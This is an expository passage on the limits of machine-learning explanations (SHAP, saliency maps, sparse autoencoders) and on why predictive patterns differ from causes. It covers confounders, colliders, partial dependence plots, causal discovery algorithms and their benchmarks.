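Conflicts remain even when everyone uses the same model. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly use post-hoc explanations. Of these, 22 said they almost always apply several methods to the same prediction, and 21 said the results often conflict. It bothers them when the methods pick different top inputs, rank them differently or give them opposite signs, but not when only the raw scores differ, since the methods use different scales. One recalled a loan denial in which a past bankruptcy counted towards the denial according to one explanation and against it according to another.

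Krishna and colleagues compared six methods:

- The gradient measures how much the output changes when an input changes slightly. SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the case.
- Gradient × input multiplies the gradient by the input's value. Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a baseline, such as an all-black image, to the actual case.
- LIME fits a simple linear model to the predictions for cases near the one in question.
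- KernelSHAP estimates how to divide the gap between this prediction and the average prediction fairly among the inputs.

One of their measures, feature agreement, is the share of the top k inputs that two explanations have in common. A stricter one, rank agreement, counts only inputs that also have the same position in both lists. For a neural network that sorted news articles by topic, rank agreement on the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. On images, agreement depended on what counted as an input. LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored patches of each picture, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while the correlation was 0.001 for integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels.

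Some of these conflicts are harmless because the methods measure different quantities. On tabular data, gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed with integrated gradients, but gradients conflicted with integrated gradients. If an input to a linear model has a weight of 3 and a current value of 0, for example, its gradient is 3 and its gradient × input is 0. Both are correct, because changing the input would change the output, but its current value adds nothing. A researcher needs to know which quantity is relevant to the hypothesis, and many users seem not to. When Krishna and colleagues asked practitioners how they resolved conflicts, 86% of the answers amounted to either an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or not knowing.

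*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more, with an adjustable amount of disagreement. This may spare users some confusion, but two methods can agree and both be misleading.

A more basic check is whether an explanation depends on the model at all. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this on image classifiers in two ways. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down. They also trained networks on shuffled labels, which made them memorise the training images and left them only able to guess on new ones. An explanation that reflects what the original network learned should change a lot in both cases.

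Gradient maps changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the network's layers, and so did maps from GradCAM, a method that highlights regions using the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM produced almost the same maps however many layers they randomised. With integrated gradients and gradient × input, the signs of the scores soon became unrelated to the original ones, but a viewer could still make out the bird in the picture, largely because both methods multiply by the image itself. They also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, which uses neither a trained model nor training data, and some looked strikingly similar. A map that only traces outlines can seem convincing because a person would look at the outlines too.

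Passing these tests is a low bar, since a map can change with the weights and still give a false account of them. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a stronger limit for methods with two properties, which SHAP and integrated gradients both have. The methods are complete, which here means that the scores for a case x add up to a fixed total:

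sum of scores = f(x) − average of f over the baseline

They are also linear, so if the model is a sum of one curve per input, each input's score depends only on its own curve and baseline.

An attribution method can have these reasonable-sounding properties and still give little information about how the model behaves near x. Imagine a lending model that uses only income. It gives a score of 0.2 at zero income, 0.7 at $40,000 and 0.6 at $50,000, and the score keeps falling for a while above $50,000. With zero income as the baseline, someone who earns $50,000 gets an attribution of 0.6 − 0.2 = +0.4. Earning a bit more would lower this person's score, though the positive attribution naturally suggests the opposite.

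Bilodeau and colleagues treat the problem as a statistical test. A user sees only the attribution and must decide whether the model's output rises or falls as an input increases near x. They prove that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Both quantities refer to the worst case. If a rule recognises every falling model with a probability of at least 80%, it also calls some rising models falling about 80% of the time or more. A user could do as well by ignoring the attribution and answering "falling" at random 80% of the time. The same limit applies when the user wants to know whether the model responds to the input at all.

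The theorem assumes that the input can vary around x and that some of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood of interest. It also assumes that the class of models is flexible enough to combine any behaviour near x with a wide choice of behaviour elsewhere. Reasonably large neural networks meet this condition, but linear models don't. The proof keeps the model fixed near x and changes it further away to give the attribution any desired value. A model that rises near x can therefore get the same score as one that falls there.

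The worst case may not be typical, and training might tend to produce networks for which attributions work, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested networks trained on five tabular and three image datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

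The theorem still allows some knowledge of a model's behaviour. Gradients are reliable for sufficiently small changes, and anyone who can run the model can change an input and watch the output. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs this takes when the output can change no faster than the input. Suppose a user wants to know whether changing ten inputs by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%. About 20,000 runs will detect such an effect over 90% of the time, without false alarms. By the same formula, a single input needs only five runs. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that may have to change together.

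A lead about how a prediction responds to one or two inputs therefore hardly needs SHAP. The knot project used a different kind of direct check, a second network given only the three selected inputs. Its accuracy confirmed that those inputs were sufficient, whether or not the gradients had described the first network correctly.

### Features that change with the random seed

Researchers can also find leads inside a network by using a sparse autoencoder to break its activity into nameable features. A number called the seed determines the autoencoder's random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same network, with the same data in the same order, and changed only the seed. They matched each feature in one autoencoder with a feature in the other to maximize total similarity.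 A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner whether they matched the directions that detect features or the directions that write them back, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

For a small language model, Pythia 160M, the two autoencoders shared 42% of their 32,768 features. For Llama 3 8B, they shared 30% of about 131,000. When Paulo and Belrose trained seven more autoencoders on Pythia, about 35% of a typical autoencoder's features still appeared in none of the other eight. Longer training increased the overlap and larger autoencoders reduced it. An older design produced more consistent features, and earlier studies that used it with fewer features had reported over 90% overlap.

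Many of the unshared features have clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. A description of it predicted quite well when it would be active, scoring 0.865 out of 1, yet its closest match under the other seed was a vague feature for characters inside longer words. A researcher who trained only the second autoencoder might never have thought of the first one's feature. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder gives a useful way of dividing up a network's activity rather than a complete list of the features the network "truly" uses.

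Different starting points lead to different solutions because the training objective has many local optima. Correlation can also contribute, as it did with the genes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together, an autoencoder trained only to reconstruct the activity cannot reliably separate them without further assumptions.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, describe two replies that make the instability look less serious. Lan and colleagues found that different autoencoders' features span similar spaces, even across language models. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features contribute little to reconstruction or prediction and cluster in small subspaces that do recur. On this view, the autoencoders find similar spaces but divide them into features differently. This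 is more reassuring for someone who wants to summarise a network's activity than for someone whose lead is one named feature.

More training data helps features reappear, up to a point. Ghosh and colleagues trained autoencoders on 5 million to 50 million tokens (pieces of text) and compared them with reference versions trained on 500 million. Reconstruction was close to the reference even at 5 million tokens. But for one design on the language model Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of features matched the reference at 5 million tokens, and 29% did at 50 million. Scores for how well a written description fits a feature did not rise consistently with more data, and sometimes fell. Neither good reconstruction nor a clear label, then, is evidence that a feature will reappear.

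Ghosh and colleagues also prove that features from smaller and larger samples eventually match if four conditions hold. The runs must have the same objective, the samples must represent the same population, training must approach the best solution, and all the best solutions must contain the same features. More data cannot guarantee the last two. They advise testing reproducibility whenever a claim concerns particular features. Researchers could, for example, train several autoencoders and keep the features that recur. However, Paulo and Belrose found that rarely active features tend not to recur, so this filter could remove unusual leads along with accidental ones.

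### Statistical checks on a discovery

Allen and colleagues review safeguards that apply to many kinds of interpretation. The simplest is data splitting, in which researchers search for important inputs in one part of the data, build a model that uses only those inputs, and test its predictions on the rest of the data. The mug-shot study followed this principle with the cases it set aside. But splitting leaves less data for the search, and a different random split may produce a different finding. It is also unclear how accurate the smaller model must be to confirm the finding, since a model with every input will often predict better.

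To test for stability, researchers repeat the search on many random subsamples and keep the findings that recur. Nicolai Meinshausen and Peter Bühlmann proposed this for the Lasso in 2010, and proved that under certain assumptions it limits the expected number of false selections. But it can discard useful inputs when they are correlated. If the Lasso selects gene A in half the subsamples and gene B in the other half, a rule that requires selection in 80% of them discards both, even though the pair predicts the disease very well. A stable finding can also be false. A straight line fitted to a curved relation may be much the same in every subsample, so Allen and colleagues call stability necessary but not sufficient. Model class reliance instead tests whether a finding survives a change of model.

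Allen and colleagues recommend combining the two checks by splitting the data many times and recording both the finding and the prediction error each time. They illustrate splitting and stability separately with k-means, which always returns the requested number of groups, even if the data contain none. When they sorted 841 book chapters by four authors into four groups, using counts of 69 common words, the groups held up well. They also sorted 761 patients with five types of tumour into five groups, using the activity of 13,244 genes, but two of those groups were not clearly separated.

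A third safeguard is statistical inference that accounts for how the input was chosen. If researchers test 1,000 irrelevant inputs at the usual 5% level, about 50 will look significant. If they then choose the strongest and calculate an ordinary confidence interval from the same data, they ignore the other 999. Selective inference corrects for this by measuring how surprising the result is given that the method selected that input. So far it mostly covers fairly simple statistical models such as the Lasso, and it assumes that the model describes the data correctly.

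Knockoffs work with any model. For each input, researchers generate an artificial copy that has the same correlations with the other inputs but no connection of its own to the outcome. They select an input only if it is clearly more useful to the model than its copy, which lets them control the expected share of false discoveries. But they must know the joint distribution of the inputs or approximate it closely. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Allen and colleagues cite a 2020 proof by Rajen Shah and Jonas Peters that no test valid for every possible distribution can detect whether an input adds information beyond the others.

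Knockoffs would not help confirm the lead about gene A either. A knockoff copy of gene A must have a correlation of 0.99 with gene B, so its correlation with gene A must be at least 0.96. The gene and its copy would therefore be almost equally useful to the model. To tell genes A and B apart, researchers would need many more patients, patients in whom the genes' activity differs, or an experiment that changes only one of them.

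## Why a predictive pattern need not be a cause

A biologist could find that gene A predicts a disease in every good model, in new patients and after correcting for false discoveries, and still be wrong that it causes the disease. These checks all use data collected without intervening. They can show that a pattern is real and stable, but it can have several explanations, and only some imply that changing gene A would change the disease.

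### Seeing and doing

Researchers draw these explanations as causal graphs, in which an arrow runs from X to Y if X directly influences Y. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give the usual formal version. Every variable follows an equation

X = f(direct causes of X, noise)

where the noise terms are independent of one another and the arrows never form a loop. An intervention replaces one of these equations with a fixed value. If an experimenter sets X to x, the variables that used to influence X no longer do, so the arrows into X disappear and all the others stay. The computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation for this is do(X = x), and it separates two quantities:

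- P(Y given X = x) is the distribution of Y among cases in which X happened to be x.
- P(Y given do(X = x)) is the distribution Y would have if someone set X to x in every case.

Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, give a simple example of a predictive pattern that is not a cause. If students who study longer get better grades, a teacher can use grades to estimate how long each student studied. But adding a few points to a student's grade does not change how long that student studied.

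Here the teacher's prediction runs against the arrow. A confounder, which influences both variables, can mislead people even when there is no arrow between them. Let Z have mean 0 and variance 1, and let

X = Z + N₁
Y = 2Z + N₂

where N₁ and N₂ are independent noise terms with mean 0 and variance 1. A regression of Y on X gives

slope = Cov(X, Y) / Var(X) = 2 · Var(Z) / (Var(Z) + Var(N₁)) = 2/2 = 1

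The fitted model, "predicted Y = X", could hardly be easier to read. It accounts for 40% of the variance in Y and will do about as well on held-back data. But X has no effect on Y. If an experimenter sets X to any value, Z does not change, so the average of Y stays at 0. A larger sample only makes the estimate of 1 more precise. If someone records Z and adds it to the regression, the weight on X drops to 0 and the weight on Z is 2, which is correct. A reader could not tell from the first model's errors that Z was missing.

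### What caused the prediction, and what causes the outcome

People who ask for a "causal explanation" may want to know what caused the model's output or what causes the outcome in the world. In the example above, raising the model's input X by 1 raises the prediction by 1, so X causes the prediction but not Y. Anyone who can run a model can find out how its output depends on its inputs, but learning what would happen to Y if X were changed in the world requires knowledge that the model does not contain.

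In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues show how easily a business could mistake a predictive pattern for a cause. The article is part of the documentation for the SHAP software, and its co-author Scott Lundberg also co-wrote the paper that introduced SHAP. They simulated 10,000 customers of a subscription service, so they knew every true effect, and trained boosted trees on eight inputs to predict who would renew. According to SHAP, customers who reported more bugs were more likely to renew, and customers with larger discounts were less likely to. In the simulation, reporting a bug has no effect on renewal and a discount slightly increases it. Customers who need the product are more likely to renew, and they also use it more, run into more bugs and bother to report them. Discounts are linked to lower renewal because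 sales staff save them for customers who seem likely to leave.

These patterns are useful for forecasting next year's revenue, but they would badly mislead a team that wanted to raise renewals. The odd direction of both patterns might make someone suspicious. Advertising is more worrying because its pattern is what most people would expect. The model associated higher advertising spending with more renewals, but the true effect was zero. Advertising depended on how much a customer used the product and how recently it had been upgraded, and both of these affected renewal. Although both were among the inputs, the training algorithm favours simple models, so it used advertising as a summary of the two real causes.

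Dillon and colleagues corrected this with double machine learning. The method predicts both advertising and renewal from the possible confounders, then tests whether the unpredicted parts of the two are related. They found no evidence that advertising affected renewal (p = 0.85). But when they applied the method to discounts, they estimated a large negative effect, because nobody had recorded how much each customer needed the product.

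The SHAP values did match the true effect for the state of the economy, which in this simulation was unrelated to every other cause of renewal. Few variables are this independent in ordinary records. Experimenters create this independence by assigning a treatment at random.

### A correct pattern that would kill patients

In the pneumonia records, patients with asthma died less often, probably because hospitals treated them more aggressively. Some invented numbers show what kind of mistake a hospital would make if it acted on such a pattern:

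| Patients | Risk of death in intensive care | Risk of death in ordinary care | Share in intensive care | Overall risk of death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With asthma | 8% | 20% | 90% | 9.2% |
| Without asthma | 5% | 12% | 10% | 11.3% |

The overall risk for patients with asthma is 0.9 · 8% + 0.1 · 20% = 9.2%. For the others, it is 0.1 · 5% + 0.9 · 12% = 11.3%. Asthma raises the risk in both kinds of care, yet asthmatic patients die less often overall.

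This case involves a mediator, a variable through which a cause acts, rather than a confounder. The mediator is the type of care, which asthma influences and which in turn influences the risk of death. Asthma also affects that risk directly. If nothing else influences both asthma and survival, the pattern is causal in one sense. Under the present admissions policy, having asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death by 2.1 percentage points because it gets the patient into intensive care.

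But a hospital doesn't decide who has asthma. It decides who gets which care, so it needs to know

P(death given asthma and do(ordinary care)) = 20%

This equals the 20% in the table only if doctors chose the type of care without regard to anything else that affects survival. If the hospital took 9.2% to mean "low risk" and moved all its asthmatic patients to ordinary care, deaths among them would rise from 92 to 200 per 1,000. A doctor with one free intensive care bed who went by the overall risks would also give it to the wrong patient, the one without asthma, whose risk it would lower by only 7 points, compared with 12 for the patient with asthma.

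A model that included the type of care as an input would show asthma raising the risk, and both models would describe the same records correctly. However, a model meant to guide admissions normally can't use the type of care, since nobody has chosen it yet. Real records are harder to use than these numbers because doctors tend to send the sickest patients to intensive care. Severity is then a confounder that makes intensive care look less effective than it is.

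### Patterns that adjustment creates

These examples might suggest that a model with more inputs is always closer to the causes. Martin and Haufe give a counterexample. A doctor measures a patient's blood glucose, G, to test for diabetes, but the patient has ignored the instruction to skip breakfast. In their simplified model,

G = 85 + 0.4 · C + 40 · D + noise

where C is the carbohydrate the patient ate, D is 1 for a patient with diabetes and 0 otherwise, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. Breakfast and diabetes are unrelated, and 15% of patients have diabetes.

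Glucose is a collider, a variable with arrows coming in from two others. Once the doctor knows its value, breakfast becomes informative about diabetes. By Bayes' rule, a reading of 130 means a 97% chance of diabetes if C was 30, but only a 0.2% chance if C was 90, because the large breakfast explains the high reading. An accurate model must therefore use breakfast, and its Shapley values (the scores that SHAP estimates) associate a larger breakfast with a lower risk of diabetes. A researcher would know that a big breakfast doesn't prevent diabetes, but might well mistake the same pattern for a protective effect if the variables were less familiar, such as the activity of two proteins.

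Another simulation by Martin and Haufe included body mass index (BMI), which raises the risk of diabetes. BMI showed the expected positive relation when it was considered alone, but its Shapley values showed a negative relation when the model also included blood glucose and long-term average blood sugar. Those two inputs were colliders because BMI and diabetes both affected them. Martin and Haufe propose a version of Shapley values that treats the other inputs as if someone had set their values rather than observed them. This removes the false pattern in both examples, but the user must usually know the causal graph already.

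Dillon and colleagues advise that when analysts are unsure whether to control for a variable, controlling for it is generally safer. They reason that unnecessary control tends to hide or split up effects, while missing control tends to suggest effects that don't exist. This advice is reasonable for variables that come before the supposed cause, but it is too optimistic as a general rule because controlling for a collider can also suggest an effect that doesn't exist.

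### The Table 2 fallacy

Epidemiologists have a name for a common misreading of models with several inputs. In many medical papers, the first table describes the participants and the second lists the coefficients of a regression. Westreich and Greenland (2013), in *The Table 2 Fallacy*, warn against reading all the coefficients in the second table as the same kind of effect. They imagine a study of whether HIV infection raises the risk of stroke:

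log odds of stroke = β₀ + β₁ · HIV + β₂ · smoking + β₃ · age

In their graph, age influences smoking, both age and smoking influence the chance of HIV infection, and all three influence stroke. Smoking and age confound the effect of HIV on stroke, so the model must include them, and β₁ is then the total effect of HIV. But the model also holds HIV fixed when estimating β₂, so β₂ is only the direct effect of smoking, the part that does not pass through HIV. β₃ is narrower still, since it leaves out any effect of age that passes through smoking or HIV.

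The problem is worse if an unrecorded variable, such as poverty, influences both smoking and stroke. If poverty affects HIV only through smoking, the estimate for HIV remains correct, because controlling for smoking and age still blocks every misleading path. But the estimate for smoking now includes some of the effect of poverty. The estimate for age is also wrong. Smoking is a collider, meaning that age and poverty both influence it, so holding it fixed creates a relation between them. If older people and poorer people both smoke more, a young smoker is more likely to be poor than an old smoker is. Strokes due to poverty then raise the stroke rate among young smokers, which makes age look less harmful than it is.

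The remedy is to fit a separate model for each effect. In the graph without poverty, a researcher would use all three variables to study HIV, drop HIV to study smoking, and use age alone to study age. *The Table 2 Fallacy*, a guide from the makers of DAGitty, a tool for drawing causal graphs, says that "at most one coefficient" per model can usually be read as a total effect. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, a primer for stroke researchers, goes further and treats the other coefficients as not worth reporting when the aim is to estimate a causal effect. Westreich and Greenland would allow them if researchers state which kind of effect each one is.

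The distinction can matter for policy. According to Wikipedia, the French government used a paper on factors associated with death from COVID-19 to define which workers were at risk. Several letters to the journal objected that the paper wrongly implied that many coefficients from one model could be read as causal, and its authors replied that they had made no causal claims. Even without a causal reading, single coefficients are a poor guide to who is at risk. Each one reflects a comparison between people who are alike in every other recorded respect, but a real person with diabetes is also more likely to be old and to have heart disease. The model's full prediction for that person would be more relevant.

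The curves in an additive model are easy to misread in the same way as coefficients. A doctor cannot tell from the pneumonia model's graphs alone which ones show a total effect, a direct effect, a confounded association or a pattern created by adjustment.

### What a Shapley value can mean

In principle, SHAP reveals the inputs one at a time in every possible order and averages how much each one changes the expected output. Inputs not yet revealed need stand-in values. Drawing these from cases that match the inputs revealed so far gives "observational" Shapley values, while drawing them from the whole dataset regardless of the revealed inputs gives "interventional" ones.

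Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) show in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that the choice matters, using a model whose output is x₁. A second input, x₂, always equals x₁ in the data, and both are 0 half the time and 1 the other half. The average output is therefore ½, and when both inputs are 1, the output is 1. In the observational version, revealing x₂ first raises the expected output from ½ to 1, because x₁ must then be 1 as well. Revealing x₂ second changes nothing. The average of these two changes is ¼, so x₂ gets half of the total credit of ½ although the model ignores it. In the interventional version, x₁ gets ½ and x₂ gets 0.

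Janzing and colleagues conclude that the interventional version is the right one, contrary to the original theoretical justification for SHAP. They apply the do-notation to the computer program. For example, they distinguish a patient's real blood pressure from the number someone enters for it, and the intervention changes only the number. The only causal fact they need is therefore that a program's inputs cause its output. The drawback is that the method also runs the model on cases that never occur, such as x₁ = 1 with x₂ = 0.

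Interventional Shapley values describe the model, though their name can suggest that they describe the world. In the confounding example, a case with X = 2 has a prediction of 2 and an interventional Shapley value of 2, which correctly describes the model even though X has no effect on Y. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* *(2026)* lists claims found in published applied papers, including that one feature matters more than another "for the underlying phenomenon" and that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the amount of its score. The first claim is about the world and needs a causal model. The second is wrong even about the predictive model, because the score measures a difference from an average, not a slope.

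In *FADO*, Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026) measured how closely SHAP scores match real effects. They simulated 500 random systems in each of eight settings and calculated how changing each input would affect the outcome. The correlation between SHAP scores and these true effects ranged from 0.34 to 0.64. The plain correlation between each input and the outcome matched the true effects equally well in one setting and better in the other seven. The exact figures depend on how the researchers built their simulations.

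SHAP can also miss real causes. If X₁ influences X₂ and X₂ influences Y, a model that has both inputs can rely entirely on X₂. X₁ then gets a low score even if changing it would change Y a great deal. Effects of the outcome, however, can get very high scores. Flaxman and colleagues took data from a real marketing experiment and added a column that was the outcome plus some noise. The model's AUC rose to 0.998, and SHAP ranked the new column first. The researchers' own method, trained to estimate the effects of interventions, also gave this column a large effect.

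### When a partial dependence plot shows a cause

A partial dependence plot shows how a model's average prediction changes with one input. To draw it for an input X, a researcher sets X to the same value x in every recorded case, leaves the other inputs as they were, averages the predictions, and repeats this for other values of x:

PD(x) = (1/n) · Σ g(x, cᵢ)

Here g is the model, n is the number of cases, and cᵢ stands for all the other inputs of case i. Zhao and Hastie noticed that this is the same calculation as Pearl's back-door adjustment formula, which dates from 1993:

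E[Y given do(X = x)] = Σ E[Y given X = x, C = c] · P(C = c)

where E means the average and the sum runs over all values c of the other inputs, C. If g is a good estimate of the average of Y for each combination of inputs, the plot shows the causal effect of X, provided that C meets two conditions:

1. X does not influence any variable in C, directly or indirectly.
2. C blocks every back-door path between X and Y, meaning every path that begins with an arrow into X.

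C blocks a path if it includes a variable on the path that is not a collider, or if the path passes through a collider and C includes neither the collider nor any of its effects. In the confounding example, X ← Z → Y is a back-door path, and including Z blocks it. A model with both X and Z as inputs therefore gives a flat plot for X, as it should, while a model without Z gives a slope of 1.

In the invented hospital, a model can meet the conditions for one input but not for another. Suppose 10% of patients have asthma and the model gives the exact risks in the table for each combination of asthma and care. To plot the effect of care, the researcher averages over asthma. Both conditions hold, because care doesn't influence whether someone has asthma, and asthma blocks the only back-door path. The plot gives a risk of 5.3% in intensive care and 12.8% in ordinary care, a true benefit of 7.5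 points. The raw death rates are 6.5% and 12.1%, a difference of 5.6 points, because asthmatic patients, who are at greater risk, make up half of those in intensive care.

The plot for asthma breaks the first condition, since asthma influences care. It gives a risk of 17.8% with asthma and 10.7% without, so asthma seems to raise the risk by about 7 points, while its total effect under present care is to lower it by 2.1 points. *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) proves that partial dependence plots show what it calls natural direct effects, which leave out any effect that passes through other inputs. For a doctor thinking about admissions, the direct effect happens to be more relevant than the total effect, but the doctor would have to know the causal graph to realise which one the plot shows. Zapata Gonzalez (2026) makes a similar point in *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine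 Learning Models for Decision Support*. If we ask what would happen if one input changed, and that input influences others, holding the others fixed gives an invalid answer, even in a fully readable model.

Before treating a plot as causal, a researcher must know which of the other inputs are affected by X, and whether anything unrecorded affects both X and the outcome. Prediction accuracy reveals neither. The records must also contain enough cases at each value of X for every kind of patient, or the model will have to extrapolate.

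Zhao and Hastie tried the idea on house-price data from 506 areas of Boston. They assumed that air pollution does not influence the other recorded features of an area and that those features block every back-door path, and they admit that both assumptions rest on their own judgement. Predicted prices hardly changed with the concentration of nitrogen oxides until it reached about 0.67 parts per 10 million, where prices dropped sharply. Zhao and Hastie leave open whether the drop is due to pollution or to remaining confounding.

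Houses further from the city's employment centres were more expensive, but with everything else held fixed, the model predicted lower prices as distance increased, mainly in areas very close to the centres. This is probably because people will pay more to live near work, but central areas have other drawbacks, such as crime. On a dataset of 398 car models, three algorithms gave conflicting results on whether slower acceleration went with better or worse fuel economy when the other inputs were fixed. The effect was small in all three, and knowing the causal graph would not have settled its direction.

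Xu, Duong and colleagues (2020), in *Causality Learning*, cite Zhao and Hastie's work and write that such plots can help to discover causal relationships. The plots help only by suggesting hypotheses. Zhao and Hastie want any hypothesis from a plot to be verified in a more carefully designed study, and say that plots should not replace randomised experiments.

The same conditions apply to readable models, because each curve of a purely additive model is its own partial dependence plot, apart from a constant. In the pneumonia model, age influences many of the other inputs, including chronic illnesses, so the first condition fails and the age curve, with its jump at 67, cannot show the total effect of growing older. The jump may reflect effects of age that act through things the hospital did not record, such as retirement. It may also include a bias like the one in the stroke example, if some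 unrecorded variable causes both chronic illness and death.

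## What recovering causal structure takes beyond a readable model

Zhao and Hastie had to assume a causal graph before they could treat their plots of Boston house prices as causal. Causal discovery is the attempt to learn such a graph from data, which takes more than an ordinary training set and a readable model. Researchers add experiments, records from several environments, or assumptions about how causal relationships show up in data. Some also build in scientific knowledge.

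### Arrows from independence

Constraint-based discovery relies on finding variables that are independent of each other, sometimes only among cases that are alike in some other respect. Suppose Z is directly connected to both X and Y, which are not directly connected to each other. There are four possible graphs:

- In X → Z → Y, X ← Z ← Y and X ← Z → Y, X and Y are related overall but independent among cases with the same Z.
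- In X → Z ← Y, X and Y are independent overall but related among cases with the same Z.

The last graph matches the example of breakfast, diabetes and blood glucose, so we could learn from records of all three that both arrows point to glucose. The other three graphs imply the same independences, so they form a Markov equivalence class, and no independence test can tell them apart.

The PC algorithm, named after its inventors Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, works as follows:

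1. Connect every pair of variables with a line.
2. Remove the line between two variables if they are independent, either overall or given some set of other variables.
3. If X and Y are both connected to Z but not to each other, and Z was not in the set that made them independent, point both arrows at Z.
4. Direct any other line for which one direction would create a loop or a collider that step 3 ruled out.

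The remaining lines stay undirected no matter how large the dataset is. In the invented hospital, asthma influences the type of care, and both influence death. No two of these variables are independent, even given the third, so the algorithm connects all three but can't direct any of the lines. A person who knows that asthma comes before admission and death comes last can direct them all.

The algorithm also assumes that no common cause has been left out, and that the data contain no independences except those the graph implies. The second assumption, called faithfulness, would fail if asthma raised the risk of death directly by exactly as much as it lowered the risk through better care. Asthma and death would then look unrelated, so the algorithm would remove a real arrow between them.

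Stronger assumptions can let researchers determine the direction of more arrows. For example, if effects are linear and the noise isn't normally distributed, researchers can predict each variable from the other and compare the errors. The error is independent of the input only when the input is the cause. With normal noise, both directions fit equally well.

### Benchmarks that gave away the answer

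Because the true graph is rarely known, researchers usually test discovery algorithms on simulated data. Two newer algorithms, NOTEARS and GOLEM, did very well on these tests. Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021), in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, traced much of this success to the scale of the variables.

In a typical simulation, each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus some noise, so variance tends to grow along the arrows. In a chain X₁ → X₂ → X₃ with weights of 1.5 and a noise variance of 1, the variances are 1, 3.25 and 8.3, so sorting the variables by variance recovers their causal order. Reisach and colleagues call the share of directed paths that lead from a lower-variance variable to a higher-variance one "varsortability". It averaged more than 0.94 in their simulations, compared with 0.5 expected by chance.

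They then wrote a deliberately simple algorithm, sortnregress, which sorts the variables by variance and predicts each one from those before it. It matched NOTEARS and GOLEM. When they rescaled every variable to a variance of 1, NOTEARS and GOLEM failed to recover the true graph or even its equivalence class. In real data, variance depends on the units, so switching from metres to millimetres multiplies it by a million. In a real dataset on protein signalling, varsortability was only 0.57.

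Rescaling the finished data does not remove every clue. In the chain above, the correlation is 0.83 between the first two variables and 0.94 between the last two, and changing the units changes neither. *A Scale-Invariant Sorting Criterion to Find a Causal Order* (2023) built a second simple baseline from a related pattern, how well the other variables predict each one. *Standardizing Structural Causal Models* (2024) proposed rescaling the variables within the simulation to remove both patterns. But *Unitless Unrestricted Markov-Consistent SCM Generation* (2025) treats only the variance pattern as an artefact, because predictability reflects causal structure in any such system. It recommends designing simulations from general principles instead of removing one artefact at a time.

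In *CausalArena*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested algorithms on a wider range of data: 1,000 synthetic systems, 100 systems modelled on real-world processes, 100 systems based on scientific formulas, and real datasets. No algorithm was best on all of them, and success on the synthetic systems did not reliably carry over to the others. Some recent algorithms, such as *FoundCause* (2026), learn in advance from many simulated systems, so a high score may mean only that the test resembles the training data. For this reason, Li and colleagues initially released only half of their systems.

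### Relations that survive a change of environment

Data from several environments, such as different hospitals or experimental settings, can show which way a causal arrow points when independence tests leave its direction undetermined. In *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) reason that predictions from an outcome's causes generally still hold when someone intervenes on the inputs. They test every set of inputs and keep those whose relation to the outcome is the same in all environments. They accept an input as a cause only if it belongs to every set they keep.

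Suppose X influences Y, and Y influences W:

Y = X + N₁
W = Y + N₂

Both noise terms have a variance of 1. The variance of X is 1 in the first environment and 4 in the second. Predicting Y gives these results:

| Inputs | First environment | Second environment | Same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | error variance 2 | error variance 5 | No |
| X | slope 1, error variance 1 | slope 1, error variance 1 | Yes |
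| W | slope 0.67 | slope 0.83 | No |
| X and W | slopes 0.5 and 0.5, error variance 0.5 | slopes 0.5 and 0.5, error variance 0.5 | Yes |

X is the only input in both sets that pass, so the method correctly identifies it as the cause. Someone who chose the most accurate model would use X and W, and might conclude that W matters as much as X.

The method can also fail to name any cause. This would have happened if only the noise in W had differed between the environments, because the distribution of Y would then have stayed the same and the set with no inputs would have passed. By design, the method lets researchers limit the chance of naming a false cause, often to 5%, but it may miss real ones. The guarantee also requires that the environments do not change how Y responds to its causes. Two hospitals that treat pneumonia differently would break this condition if Y were death and the treatment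 were not recorded.

*Discussion of Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen* (2016) welcomed the link between prediction and causation but raised a problem for causal discovery in general. A discovered graph is hard to check using only the data at hand, so analysts may not know whether to trust it.

### Experiments on genes

Experiments can provide that check. *CausalBench* (Chevalley, Roohani and colleagues, 2022) used measurements of gene activity in about 325,000 human cells from two cell lines. In most of the cells, scientists had used the gene-editing technology CRISPR to reduce the activity of one gene. They targeted 622 genes in one line and 383 in the other, and left about 22,000 cells untreated for comparison.

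Chevalley and colleagues held back a fifth of the data and had each algorithm list arrows between genes. For an arrow from gene A to gene B, they measured how much B's activity in the held-back cells changed when A was reduced. They also sampled gene pairs that an algorithm had left unconnected and counted how often reducing one gene changed the other.

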